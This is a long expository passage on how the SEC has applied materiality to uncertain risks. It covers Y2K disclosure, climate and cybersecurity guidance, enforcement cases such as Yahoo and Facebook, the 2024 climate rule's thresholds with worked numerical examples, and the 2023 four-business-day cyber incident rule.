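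The phrase "reasonably likely worst case" is awkward because the worst case is usually unlikely. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure* (1998) explained that it meant the effect on a company if the company's systems stopped working and it had to use its contingency plan. Companies did not have to discuss possible catastrophes, such as the collapse of the power grid, unless they learned that a material disruption was reasonably likely. But if a manufacturer's only supplier of a component would not say whether its parts would work, the manufacturer had to tell investors that it could not determine whether its own products would work.

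The most frequent question was what good disclosure looked like. The SEC declined to give an example at that point, because companies might copy it as boilerplate.

### Protection from lawsuits

Companies feared being sued if they described their Year 2000 readiness and turned out to be wrong. In October 1998 the U.S. Congress limited that risk with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998). Anyone suing over a false Year 2000 statement generally had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the statement was material and that whoever made it knew it was false, intended to deceive, or was reckless about its accuracy. If a company labelled a written statement a "year 2000 readiness disclosure", the company's opponents in a lawsuit generally could not use it to prove that its contents were true. The Act did not restrict enforcement by government agencies.

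The Act gave SEC filings much less protection. In lawsuits under the securities laws, it did not protect statements in SEC filings, such as the 10-K, or in material accompanying an offer to sell securities. It did protect letters to customers and notices on websites. The Act may still have improved filings indirectly, because suppliers less worried about lawsuits could answer questionnaires more openly, and their customers needed those answers to finish their own assessments.

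For their filings, companies had to rely on the safe harbors for forward-looking statements that Congress created in 1995. These covered estimates of future repair costs and timetables for the remaining work, if the company added meaningful warnings specific to its situation and did not know the statement was false. They did not cover historical facts, such as how much the company had already spent or whether it had a contingency plan, and they applied only to private lawsuits in federal court.

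### What the filings contained

The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, wrote to executives of more than 9,000 companies about the release. That December the agency's staff searched for reports that did not mention the Year 2000 problem and sent 973 letters asking companies to explain the omission or amend their reports. The staff also compared what 349 companies had disclosed before and after the release (SEC, 1999). The table's first column covers their annual reports for 1997, and the second covers their quarterly reports for the period ending in September 1998.

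| Subject | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to computer systems | 76% | 98% |
| Exposure to outside parties | 32% | 87% |
| Estimated completion dates for the stages of repair | 6% | 74% |
| Worst case scenario | 0% | 68% |
| Estimated future repair costs | 19% | 60% |
| Contingency planning | 0% | 59% |
| Amounts already spent on repairs | 7% | 41% |
| Figures on repairs to equipment other than computer systems | 0% | 17% |

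Some of this improvement would probably have happened without the release, because by the second set of reports the companies were nine months closer to the deadline and knew more about their systems. The staff also selected only companies that had already discussed the problem, so the table excludes those that hadn't. But the rise from zero to 68% in disclosure of worst case scenarios is hard to attribute to the passage of time alone, since the SEC had just asked for that information.

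The figures measure only whether a company addressed a subject, not how well. The staff still wanted better explanations of worst cases and more figures on costs. *Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues in Corporate Financial Reports* (Kintzele, Kintzele and Kwiatkowski, 1999) examined the annual reports of 51 S&P 500 companies whose financial years ended in the second half of 1998. All gave some information about the problem, but very few covered everything the SEC required and recommended, and some reports were severely deficient. IR Impact's *Countdown continues* (1999) was more positive, noting that private organizations in Europe and the United States had also found better disclosure by the start of 1999.

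The widespread failures that many people had feared did not happen in January 2000. Companies had spent heavily on repairs, so the lack of widespread failures does not show that the disclosures were unnecessary. However, investors could not compare most of the worst-case scenarios with an actual disaster.

### The 2010 climate guidance

Unlike the Year 2000 problem, which had a fixed date, climate change would impose its costs over decades, and some of those costs depended on laws that legislators had not yet passed. Large investors had petitioned the SEC since 2007 to explain what companies should disclose. Meanwhile, three energy companies, Xcel, Dynegy and AES, had agreed in settlements with New York's attorney general to disclose more about climate risks in their annual reports. In January 2010 the SEC approved guidance in a 3–2 party-line vote, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Issues Interpretive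 Guidance Regarding Climate Change Disclosure*.

The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Disclosure Related to Climate Change* (release 33-9106, 2010) covers four ways in which climate change can trigger disclosure under existing rules. The first is legislation and regulation, which can force a company to buy emission allowances or install new equipment, or let it profit by selling allowances it doesn't need. The second is international agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol, which could affect American companies with foreign operations even though the United States had not ratified it.

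The third trigger covers the indirect consequences of regulation and business trends. Demand might fall for high-emission products and rise for cleaner ones, and a company might lose customers if the public learned how much it polluted. The last trigger is physical damage. Floods might damage a company's coastal factories, and a bank might lose money if its borrowers owned property on the coast.

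The SEC applied the two-step test to pending legislation, so managers had to assume that a bill would become law unless they determined that this was not reasonably likely. When the guidance came out, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade allowances, and the Senate was considering a similar one. The managers of a coal-burning power company could hardly have concluded that such legislation was unlikely to pass. It never became law, which shows that the test can require companies to discuss events that never happen.

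The SEC also told managers, in a footnote to the guidance, to make sure they had enough information about their company's greenhouse gas emissions to judge how a law would affect it. But it did not require companies that lacked this information to tell investors, although it had required companies to disclose unfinished Year 2000 assessments. Nor did it require companies to assume that their efforts to adapt would fail.

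The SEC also did not specify how far ahead companies had to look. It said that the right period depended on the company and the trend, and that the time horizon could affect whether a matter was material. A company facing a risk of flooding in 2050 could therefore reasonably conclude that it did not have to disclose that risk in 2010.

The guidance may have added to the confusion over which test applied. In its discussion of MD&A, the SEC quoted the probability/magnitude test from *Basic*, which it had rejected for MD&A in 1989. A few paragraphs later it set out the two-step test, without explaining how the two tests related.

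### The 2011 and 2018 cybersecurity guidance

The SEC's cyber guidance differs from its climate guidance because a cyberattack can be both a risk and an event that has already happened. The SEC's *CF Disclosure Guidance* (2011) gave the views of the staff who review company filings, and the Commission neither approved nor disapproved it. The staff told companies to consider how likely attacks were and how much they could cost, taking into account past incidents, known threats and the quality of their defences. They warned against presenting risks that could apply to any company. But companies did not have to publish details that would give attackers a "roadmap" to their systems.

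The staff also said that if hackers had installed malicious software in a company's systems and compromised customer data in a material attack, telling investors that such an attack "may occur" probably would not be enough. The company might have to describe the attack and its consequences.

In February 2018 the Commission itself issued guidance (SEC, 2018). It repeated most of the staff's advice and listed factors that could make an incident material, including the importance of the stolen information, the effect on operations, and harm to the company's reputation or its relations with customers and suppliers. It cited the probability/magnitude test for both risks and incidents. When an incident has already happened, the probability to assess is that of further harm, such as lawsuits or lost customers.

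The Commission accepted that a company needs time to understand an attack and may have to cooperate with the police. But it said an ongoing investigation would not on its own justify withholding news of a material incident. It also told companies to make sure technical staff passed information about attacks to the people who decide on disclosure, and to stop insiders from trading before investors knew about an attack.

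Even so, neither document set a deadline for reporting an attack. Companies could report attacks on Form 8-K, and many did, but this was voluntary until the SEC's 2023 rule.

### Widespread mentions, little detail

Companies quickly began to mention cyber risk in their annual reports. A survey by the insurance broker Willis, cited in SEC (2018), found cyber risk factors in about 88% of the reports that public Fortune 500 companies filed in 2012, the first full year after the staff's guidance. By 2015, more than 88% of companies in the much broader Russell 3000 index disclosed the risk. A warning this common does little to help investors tell well-defended companies from careless ones.

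Electric utilities, for which emissions were central to the business, provide similar evidence on climate. In a survey by their trade association, which the SEC reported in 2010, 95% of the responding companies said their filings mentioned greenhouse gases. Only 34% said they discussed the quantities they emitted, and 23% the cost of complying with climate rules. The survey predates the guidance, so it cannot show whether the guidance worked.

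In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tried to determine how well companies were disclosing environmental problems. It could not reach a firm answer, because an outsider cannot tell whether a company that discloses nothing has anything material to disclose. GAO recommended that the SEC keep better track of the findings from its reviews of filings.

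GAO returned to the subject in a February 2018 report on climate-related risks. It noted that some disclosures used generic language and that companies put similar information in different parts of their reports, which made comparison difficult. It also noted that SEC reviewers rely mainly on companies' own judgments of what is material and may not see the detailed information behind them. A reviewer who reads a vague paragraph about floods needs to know where the company's factories are and how it has insured them to judge whether the vagueness matters.

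### Yahoo and the attacks that companies withheld

In December 2014 Yahoo's security team learned that Russian hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of user accounts, including email addresses, birth dates and encrypted passwords. For nearly two years, Yahoo's filings warned investors about the risk of data breaches without revealing this one. The company disclosed it in September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon. Yahoo's share price fell by about 3%, and after the company revealed a second large breach, Verizon cut the purchase price by $350 million.

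In April 2018 Yahoo, by then called Altaba, agreed to pay $35 million to settle the SEC's charges without admitting or denying them. It was the SEC's first case against a public company for failing to disclose a cyber breach. The agency said it did not want to second-guess good-faith disclosure decisions, but that Yahoo's managers and lawyers had not properly considered whether they had to tell investors.

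It is hard to know how typical Yahoo was, because successful cover-ups stay hidden. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, addressed this by comparing attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with those they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Their sample covers six years, during which public companies reported only dozens of data breaches. They estimated that share values fell by about 3.6% for withheld attacks and 0.7% for disclosed ones in the month when the attack came to light. They concluded that managers tend to disclose milder attacks and withhold more severe ones.

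From these price changes, they also estimated that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has occurred. As investors grow more suspicious, the company benefits less from keeping quiet, and at some point the benefit is no longer worth the risk of being caught. As a simplified example, suppose an attack would reduce the value of a $1 billion company by $36 million. If investors see a 10% chance of an attack, the share price already reflects $3.6 million of the loss, and keeping quiet avoids the other $32.4 million for now. If they see a 40% chance, the price reflects $14.4 million, and keeping quiet avoids only $21.6 million.

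The gap between 3.6% and 0.7% probably overstates the difference in severity. Outsiders are more likely to discover a large attack than a small one, so the sample may be missing minor attacks that companies withheld. Investors may have been punishing companies for the concealment as well as the attack. The pattern is still concerning, because if managers had disclosed every attack that investors would care about, the discovery of a withheld one should have had little effect on the share price.

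Amir and colleagues suggested that regulators who want investors to learn about attacks should consider tighter requirements. In a later study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that insiders traded significantly on attacks their companies were withholding. Managers were less likely to trade before disclosure where state law clearly required the company to report the attack than where the decision was largely theirs. This is some of the best evidence from the period that a definite duty changes behavior in a way that a general standard does not, although the duty came from state data breach laws rather than securities law.

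### Risks that had already happened

Shareholders, unlike the SEC, can rarely sue over a pure omission. But a company may have told them a half-truth if it warns that something harmful "could occur" when it already has. Two decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, made this argument a serious legal threat to companies.

The first involved Google+, Google's social network. In March 2018 Google found a software bug that had exposed private profile data to outside developers for about three years. It fixed the bug without announcing it. In the next two quarterly reports Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors there had been no material changes to its risk factors, which included warnings about privacy and security failures. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug that October. According to the shareholders who sued, Google's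 legal and policy staff had warned in a memo that disclosure would attract regulators' attention.

A trial court dismissed the case, but in *In re Alphabet* (2021) the Ninth Circuit revived much of it. It held that a warning about risks can mislead investors if it doesn't alert them that some of those risks may already have materialized. The bug could still matter to investors after Google fixed it, because Google's business depended on users' trust and the bug had exposed their data for years. The court decided only that the shareholders had alleged enough for the case to continue. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

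The second case concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook knew about the misuse by the end of 2015. Its annual report for 2016 warned that improper access to user data could harm its reputation and business, but did not mention that such access had occurred. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had presented the misuse as hypothetical. Shareholders also sued, and in *In re Facebook* (2023) the Ninth Circuit allowed their claims about these warnings to proceed. The majority held that the warnings could mislead even if Facebook did not yet know whether the misuse would hurt its business.

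One judge dissented on this point. He read the warning as being about damage to Facebook's business, and the shareholders had not shown that such damage had occurred by the time the company filed the report. On that reading, the event had happened but the risk had not yet materialized. Facebook made a related argument to the Supreme Court, that reasonable investors understand risk factors as statements about the future, not the past. The Sixth Circuit had taken a similar view in a 2015 case against the restaurant company Yum! Brands.

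The Supreme Court heard arguments in the case in November 2024 but dismissed the appeal later that month as "improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have taken the case. It gave no reasons. The Ninth Circuit's decision therefore stands but doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

The Ninth Circuit has the better argument when the company knows about a serious past event. An investor who reads that hackers "could" steal customer data will not usually suspect that the company is already dealing with a theft. The argument is weaker for a minor incident that ended years ago, because listing every such incident would bury the important ones. Companies can also protect themselves by writing "we have experienced and may again experience attacks", which is true of nearly every large company and gives investors almost no information.

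### Did the general standard work?

Supporters of the general standard can point out that the SEC addressed three different risks without waiting for new rules. Year 2000 disclosure improved within months. When Yahoo and Facebook misled investors, the SEC could act under provisions far older than the breaches. When it proposed withdrawing its climate rule, the SEC (2026) argued that disclosure based on each company's own circumstances serves investors best, and that companies often volunteer more when investors ask for it. There is some support for the second claim, since more than 500 American companies answered a 2009 climate questionnaire from the Carbon Disclosure Project, which collected the information for 475 large investors.

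Critics can use the same example to argue that the filings were not giving investors what they wanted, since investors had to obtain the information through a private questionnaire. A voluntary system also leaves out companies that prefer not to answer, and about a third of the companies that responded worldwide kept their answers from the public. The findings of Amir and colleagues suggest that managers used their discretion to withhold the worst news about cyberattacks. Enforcement came years later and reached only a few companies.

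The evidence that companies disclosed boilerplate is stronger for climate and cyber risk than for the Year 2000 problem, probably because the SEC applied the materiality standard differently. In 1998 it told companies to assume the worst about their own systems, specified four subjects they had to cover, and wrote to hundreds that had left the problem out. On climate and cyber risk it mostly gave companies factors to consider, and a company that had not studied its exposure did not have to tell investors so. Companies also all faced the same Year 2000 deadline, so investors could compare their progress. The success of the Year 2000 release is therefore weak evidence for leaving materiality entirely to managers.

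## The climate disclosure rule, 2022 to March 2024

In March 2022 the SEC proposed to list what companies must disclose about climate change, as it had for the Year 2000 problem, instead of relying on its 2010 guidance. On March 6, 2024 it adopted a much-reduced version by three votes to two.

The rule never took effect. The SEC suspended it a month after adopting it because of lawsuits, and proposed to rescind it in May 2026. It is still a useful example because the SEC used several methods in one rule to decide which uncertain information companies must disclose. Most items depended on materiality, one had a fixed percentage threshold, and one had no threshold.

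### Why the SEC majority wanted more than guidance

By 2022 most large companies were publishing some information about climate change. In its adopting release, which explained the final rule, the SEC cited a study of the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 of the largest US companies. Almost 90% of them disclosed some climate information and 60% disclosed information about their emissions, according to Davis Polk's *Amid storm of controversy, SEC adopts final climate disclosure rules*. The share of US companies reporting emissions from their own operations rose from 24% in 2018 to 47% in 2022, according to S&P Global figures in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Materiality Under the SEC’s Climate Risk Rule*.

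The SEC majority objected to the quality of companies' existing climate disclosures. Much of the information appeared in sustainability reports, which companies publish outside their SEC filings, using one or more of several private frameworks. Lawyers and accountants usually check these reports less carefully than a 10-K. In a brief defending the rule in court, the SEC (2024) described the existing disclosures as "inconsistent, difficult to compare, and often boilerplate". SEC staff had also been writing to companies to ask why their sustainability reports contained so much more climate information than their filings.

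The March 2022 proposal would have required every company to report its Scope 1 and Scope 2 greenhouse gas emissions, whether or not they were material, according to *The SEC's Final Climate Disclosure Rules* (2024). Scope 1 emissions come directly from operations that the company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and trucks. Scope 2 emissions come from generating the electricity, steam, heat or cooling that it buys. Many companies would also have had to report Scope 3 emissions, which come from the rest of the value chain, including suppliers and the customers who use the products. Companies would also have had to show the effects of severe weather and of the shift to cleaner energy line by line in their financial statements, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

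The SEC received about 24,000 letters, of which more than 4,500 were unique. Opponents objected that many of the requirements had no materiality qualifier and would produce a large volume of information that investors did not need. Commissioner Hester Peirce, who voted against the 534-page proposal, wrote that it lacked, among other things, "a materiality limitation" and a convincing reason to think that existing rules did not already cover material climate risks (Peirce 2022).

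### What the final rule required

The SEC dropped Scope 3 emissions disclosure from the final rule, citing the burden on companies and their suppliers, and doubts about the data. It also added materiality qualifiers to most of the remaining requirements. The table follows the rule text in Free Writings' *Regulation S-K Subpart 1500* (2024), except for the last two rows, which follow Free Writings' *Regulation S-X Disclosure Requirements* (2024).

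| Subject | When a company had to disclose it |
|---|---|
| Board's oversight of climate risks | No materiality qualifier |
| Management's role, and processes for managing climate risks | For material climate risks |
| Climate risks and their effects | If they have had, or are reasonably likely to have, a material impact on the company |
| Transition plan | If the company has adopted one to manage a material transition risk |
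| Scenario analysis | If the company uses it and concludes from the results that a risk is reasonably likely to have a material impact |
| Internal carbon price | If using it is material to how the company evaluates and manages a risk it has disclosed |
| Targets and goals | If they have materially affected, or are reasonably likely to materially affect, the company |
| Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions | If material, and only for larger companies |
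| Scope 3 emissions | Never |
| Costs of severe weather | If they reach 1% of a figure in the accounts and exceed a minimum amount |
| Carbon offsets and renewable energy certificates | If they are a material part of the plan for meeting a disclosed target |

A transition risk is the risk that new laws, technologies or customer preferences will hurt a company as the economy moves away from fossil fuels. Scenario analysis means estimating how a company would fare under several possible climate futures. An internal carbon price is a cost per ton of emissions that a company uses in its planning, for example when choosing between two factory designs.

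The rule used financial materiality only. It defined climate-related risks as negative effects on the company's business, results or financial condition, so a company did not have to describe the harm its emissions did to others.

Three of the items applied only to companies that had already done some work. A company that had never run a scenario analysis, set a carbon price or adopted a transition plan had nothing to report under those headings. The known trends test has the same gap. The rule's conditions could also discourage companies from planning. If two utilities face the same material risk and only one adopts a transition plan, that utility has to describe the plan, update investors on it every year and report its material costs, while the other has to disclose only the risk.

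The SEC partly offset this with a safe harbor. Investors generally could not sue over honest forward-looking statements about transition plans, scenario analysis, carbon prices or targets. Like the 1995 safe harbors, this one excluded historical facts. It also excluded the emissions figures.

Outside the financial statements, the rule's disclosure requirements generally depended on materiality, and the main exception was board oversight. A company had to describe how its board oversaw climate risks, name any responsible committee and explain how that committee learned about the risks, even if none of the risks was material. Compliance costs little, but an investor in a company with no material climate risk would probably learn little from the disclosure.

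### Risks decades away

The rule required a company to state whether each material climate risk was reasonably likely to appear in the next 12 months, and separately whether it was reasonably likely to appear after that. The SEC took this split from the MD&A rules. The rule set no end date for the later period, so a flood expected in 2030 and one expected in 2070 both counted as long-term.

The SEC argued in the adopting release that risks to distant cash flows can be important now, because share prices reflect profits that may be years away. It was responding to some critics who thought climate risks were too distant to matter to investors today. For example, an investor who discounts future money at 7% a year would value a $500 million loss that is certain to occur in ten years at about $254 million today, and the same loss in thirty years at about $66 million.

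The SEC referred companies to its 2020 release on MD&A for the meaning of "reasonably likely", so managers had to apply the two-step test. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post argues that the probability/magnitude test from *Basic* also supports broad climate disclosure, because the damage could be great even where the probability is hard to measure. The SEC, however, had rejected the *Basic* test for MD&A.

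The open-ended second period makes the difference between the two tests smaller than it looks. Suppose a company's main plant stands on a coast where the chance of a ruinous hurricane is 2% a year, and one year's weather doesn't affect the next. The chance of at least one such hurricane is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

where *n* is the number of years. Over one year it is 2%, which managers might reasonably call remote. Over ten years it is about 18%, and over thirty years about 45%. The same plant in the same place therefore passes or fails the first step of the test depending on how far ahead its managers look, and the rule left that choice largely to them.

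### When emissions are material

A company could not determine whether its emissions were material from their size alone. The SEC told companies to apply the Supreme Court's ordinary definition of materiality, and gave two examples of when emissions might meet it. Investors might need the figures to see whether the emissions exposed the company to a material transition risk, such as a new carbon tax, or to check the company's progress towards a target or plan that the rule required it to disclose.

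The SEC also warned that a material transition risk did not automatically make a company's emissions material. For example, a law banning the sale of gasoline cars could destroy much of a carmaker's business. But the law would apply to the technology in the cars, so emissions from the carmaker's factories would be a poor measure of the risk.

According to Deloitte's *Comprehensive Analysis of the SEC’s Landmark Climate Disclosure Rule* (2024), emissions might also be material if a company had significant operations in places where the law required it to report them and it could face large penalties for not doing so. A company that found only its Scope 1 or only its Scope 2 emissions material would report only those.

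Lawyers disagreed about how much freedom this left. Davis Polk thought the SEC had "tipped the scales" towards disclosure in some passages. Environmentalists worried that companies could disclose too little. The Sierra Club's *Preliminary Analysis of Climate Risk Disclosure Rule* (2024) pointed out that the SEC had described investors as treating emissions as a "central measure" of transition risk, but had then let companies decide whether to report them. The SEC added the qualifier because of cost. It did not claim that the securities laws required it, and 30 securities law professors had written to say that they did not.

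Only larger companies had to make this judgment. The rule covered "large accelerated filers", with publicly held shares worth at least $700 million, and most "accelerated filers", with publicly held shares worth between $75 million and $700 million. Smaller reporting companies and recently listed "emerging growth companies" were exempt. Under the gradual schedule in the SEC's fact sheet, *The Enhancement and Standardization of Climate-Related Disclosures* (2024), the largest companies would have reported material emissions for financial years beginning in 2026. An independent expert would have had to check the figures at a basic level ("limited assurance") from 2029 and more thoroughly ("reasonable assurance") from 2033.

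### Measuring in order to judge

Under the materiality qualifier, a company has to report its emissions only if they are material, but it may have to measure them to find out. Mark Uyeda, the other commissioner who voted against the final rule, argued in *A Climate Regulation under the Commission's Seal* (2024) that even companies that disclosed nothing would spend considerable resources gathering climate information, potentially including their emissions. They would need it because the SEC requires companies to have effective procedures for deciding what to disclose, and it had recently brought cases against companies whose procedures were inadequate.

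The problem affects some companies more than others, because a rough estimate is often enough. Companies usually calculate emissions by multiplying the amount of an activity, such as gallons of fuel burned, by an emission factor, which in Deloitte's example is 9.75 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gallon. The table applies that factor to three invented companies that each earn $100 million a year before tax and are reasonably likely to face a carbon tax of $50 a metric ton.

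| Fuel burned a year | Emissions | Cost of the tax | Share of annual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 gallons | 975 tons | $49,000 | 0.05% |
| 10 million gallons | 97,500 tons | $4.9 million | 4.9% |
| 200 million gallons | 1.95 million tons | $97.5 million | 97.5% |

The first company doesn't need a better estimate, because even if its figure is wrong by a factor of ten, the tax would cost it only 0.5% of its profit. The third company's emissions are clearly material, so it would have to measure them properly in any case. The second company's decision is harder. An error of 20% in either direction puts the cost anywhere between 3.9% and 5.9% of profit, and managers would also have to consider how likely the tax is and whether investors care about the emissions for other reasons. That company would probably have to do most of the measuring before it could defend a decision to report nothing.

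The qualifier therefore saves companies near the borderline the cost of publishing their emissions figures and having them checked, but little of the cost of collecting them. This is a serious weakness, since the SEC added the qualifier mainly to reduce costs. It matters less for companies that already measured their emissions for other reasons, as many of the largest did. Data from ISS-Corporate's *SEC Adopts Climate Disclosure Rule* suggest that these companies were concentrated in materials, utilities and energy, where emissions are most likely to be material. Reporting was least common in communications, finance and health care.

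### The 1% threshold for severe weather

In a note to its audited financial statements, however, a company had to disclose what it had spent and lost because of severe weather and "other natural conditions", including hurricanes, floods, drought, wildfires and rising seas. It had to compare the total with two thresholds, but did not have to decide whether the amount was material or whether climate change had caused the event.

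For costs and losses that reduce the year's profit, the threshold was 1% of the absolute value of pre-tax income or loss, with no disclosure required below $100,000. For costs recorded as assets, such as rebuilding a warehouse, it was 1% of the absolute value of shareholders' equity, with a minimum of $500,000. Companies had to apply both thresholds before subtracting insurance payments.

For example, a company with $2 billion of pre-tax income would have a $20 million threshold for costs charged against profit. If it spent $9 million on repairs after a hurricane and wrote off $12 million of flooded equipment in the same year, it would have to disclose the full $21 million. This would be true even if its insurers paid $15 million, leaving a net loss of only $6 million, or 0.3% of its pre-tax income. It would have to disclose the $15 million recovery separately.

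Suppose the company also spends $50 million rebuilding a dock, which it records as an asset, and has $8 billion of shareholders' equity. The threshold for costs recorded as assets is $80 million, so the company doesn't have to disclose the cost of the dock, even though it is its largest weather cost.

Because the first threshold depends on each year's profit, the same $21 million can fall on either side of it.

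| Pre-tax result | 1% of the result | Threshold that applies | Must the company disclose $21 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion income | $30 million | $30 million | No |
| $2 billion income | $20 million | $20 million | Yes |
| $2 billion loss | $20 million | $20 million | Yes |
| $5 million income | $50,000 | $100,000 | Yes |

In the last case, a company that nearly broke even would have to disclose $100,000 in weather costs, which would hardly matter to a business of its size. An investor comparing two years of notes might also think the weather had worsened when only profits had fallen.

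If a storm was a "significant contributing factor" in a cost, the whole amount counted, and companies did not have to work out how much of it was due to the weather. Deloitte gives the example of a hurricane that breaks old windows. The company counts the full cost of replacing them, even if newer windows might have survived. The SEC did not define "significant" or "severe weather event", so each company would have had to write its own policy on what to include, and two companies hit by the same heavy rain could have reported different totals.

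A fixed percentage is easier to apply than a general standard, but a company with $2 billion of income still has to find and add up its weather costs at every site to know that they come to less than $20 million. The 1% threshold is also far below accountants' 5% rule of thumb, which the SEC's staff had refused to treat as decisive. The SEC could reply that it used the threshold to collect comparable data on past costs, not to define materiality. Past costs are much easier to count than future ones.

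### The case for the rule

The supporters' best argument was that disclosure would make companies easier to compare. Two steelmakers might each earn $400 million a year, while one emits 2 million tons of carbon dioxide and the other 5 million. A carbon price of $50 a ton would cost the first $100 million and the second $250 million, so their profits would fall to $300 million and $150 million. Investors who see only this year's profits would value the companies equally. The asset manager Manulife Investment Management described a similar calculation for a steel company in its letter to the SEC, which the CLS Blue Sky Blog post quotes.

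The final rule would have given investors less information about emissions than the proposal. Under the proposal, investors could have looked up the emissions of any company. Under the final rule, a missing figure might mean that the company emits little, or that it emits a lot but its managers judged the amount immaterial. Caroline Crenshaw, a commissioner who voted for the rule, regretted the removal of Scope 3 reporting and noted that users of the information had wanted emissions reporting without a materiality qualifier (Crenshaw, in *Statement by Commissioner Crenshaw on Final Rules Regarding Mandatory Climate Risk Disclosures*).

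Supporters also pointed to demand from investors. Ceres, a nonprofit that campaigns for climate disclosure, analysed letters from more than 300 institutional investors that together owned or managed over $50 trillion. Between 95% and 100% supported each of the proposal's main provisions. These investors chose to write, so they may not be typical, but they included some of the largest asset managers. BlackRock told the SEC that it already used emissions estimates to judge a company's exposure to climate risk, and Fidelity called Scope 1 and 2 data "table stakes". The law professor John Coffee argued that courts should presume that information is material if investors holding most of the market want it.

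Coffee's argument supports a general rule better than it supports disclosure by any particular company. Investors may want emissions figures from every company for comparison, even if they learn nothing important from a small software firm's figures. A standardized measure can therefore be useful across the market without being material at every company. This is a good reason for a rule with no materiality qualifier, but it supports the rule the SEC adopted, which has one, less well.

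Index funds need the information mainly for voting because, as the former SEC commissioner Robert Jackson has pointed out, they have to buy whatever shares are in their index. The rule served them poorly because it let companies report emissions as late as their second-quarter filing, which the Sierra Club noted usually comes after the annual meeting. A company whose year ends in December might hold its meeting in May and publish its emissions in August.

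### The dissents

Peirce and Uyeda agreed that companies should disclose material climate risks, but thought existing rules already required it. Peirce objected mainly that the final rule gave climate "special treatment" (Fortune, 2024). Companies face many serious risks, and she saw no good reason for climate to take up so much of their filings and their directors' attention. She called some of the data "high-priced guesses" and, according to Davis Polk, argued that the rule "embraces materiality in name only".

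Uyeda said that no other rule made companies explain expenses because they exceeded 1% of pre-tax income. He also said that companies had no comparable duty to disclose their targets for developing products or winning customers, which usually matter more to shareholders. He expected companies to report immaterial information because they worried that someone would later judge their decisions with hindsight, much as the Supreme Court had feared in *TSC*.

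Uyeda also argued more broadly that activists were using securities law for political ends. He said they buy a few shares, press companies for information as "investors", and then cite their own demands as proof that the SEC should require it from every company. Some shareholders do buy shares for this purpose, but that does not describe BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and Fidelity well. Together they managed about $20 trillion, and they supported the proposal while asking for changes. Uyeda had a stronger argument that the SEC should have considered whether the benefits to an ordinary investor outweighed the cost, since the asset managers asking for the data would not be paying for most of it.

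The rule attached materiality to most of its items and dropped Scope 3, so "in name only" is too strong a criticism of the whole rule. It does fit the board oversight item and the weather note, which had no materiality qualifier. It also partly fits the emissions item, because judging whether emissions were material could cost nearly as much as reporting them.

### Whether share prices reflect climate information

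If climate information matters to investors, it should affect what they pay for shares. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post cites studies finding that companies with high emissions tend to trade at a discount or have to offer higher returns to attract investors. The post gives no figures for either effect.

The two findings are closely related, because investors who demand a higher return will pay less for the same profits. Investors who require an 8% return would pay $1.25 billion for a company that earns $100 million a year indefinitely ($100 million divided by 0.08). If the company's emissions make them require 8.5%, they would pay about $1.18 billion, or 6% less.

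A discount of this kind would suggest that investors care about emissions, but it would not show that they need a new rule to learn about them. It could even suggest that they don't need one, since investors can only mark down a high-emitting company if they already have some idea of what it emits. High emitters also differ from other companies in ways that affect their value, such as industry, age and how much machinery they own, so a study has to separate those effects from the effect of emissions.

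The letters from investors are more direct evidence, though their writers wanted the rule. Wellington Management gave eight examples of climate information that had changed its view of an investment. It sold shares in an energy company that had not allowed for flooding at a new plant, and avoided some utilities' debt because the price did not reflect the risk of wildfires. It also told the SEC that it could not find enough data to do the same analysis for many companies. The eight examples concerned particular plants, water supplies and spending plans, and none depended on a company's total emissions. They therefore support the rule's requirement to describe material climate risks more than its requirement to report emissions.

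The value of disclosing emissions depends on how far investors' estimates are from the truth. If investors think a steelmaker emits 4 million tons a year and it reports 5 million, the extra million tons would cost it $50 million a year at a carbon price of $50 a ton. If they had already estimated 5 million, the report adds almost nothing to the total mix of information, however large the company's emissions are.

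## The four-business-day rule for cyber incidents, 2022 to 2023

On March 9, 2022, the SEC proposed requiring companies to report serious cyberattacks quickly. It adopted a narrower version, Release 33-11216, on July 26, 2023. The vote was three to two, with both Republican commissioners opposed (Mitchell, 2023, *SEC holds firm on essential elements of new cyber rule*).

Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of finding it material. Under Item 106 of Regulation S-K, it must also describe in each annual report how it manages cyber risk. Before the rule, companies had only the 2011 and 2018 guidance, which set no deadline.

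Item 1.05 applies only after an incident has occurred, so managers don't have to estimate how likely an attack is. They still have to judge the incident's consequences, often weeks before they know what it will cost.

### When the clock starts

The four business days start when the company determines that the incident is material, not when the attack happens or is discovered. In *Cybersecurity Disclosure*, Erik Gerding (2023), who directed the SEC division that reviews company filings, explained that a company often cannot judge materiality on the day it discovers an attack. The table shows the process for an invented retailer in 2024.

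| Date | What happens | Effect under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, February 12 | Hackers enter the retailer's systems | None |
| Monday, March 4 | The retailer discovers them | It must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether the incident is material |
| Thursday, March 14 | Managers find the incident material | The four business days start to run |
| Wednesday, March 20 | Form 8-K is due | The retailer reports what it knows and lists what it doesn't |
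| Tuesday, April 9 | The retailer works out that it will lose $40 million in sales | Another four business days start to run |
| Monday, April 15 | An amended Form 8-K is due | The retailer adds the figure |

Investors learn of the attack 16 days after the retailer did and 37 days after it began. If managers had found the attack material on Saturday, March 16, the following Monday would have counted as the first business day, and the report would have been due on Thursday, March 21.

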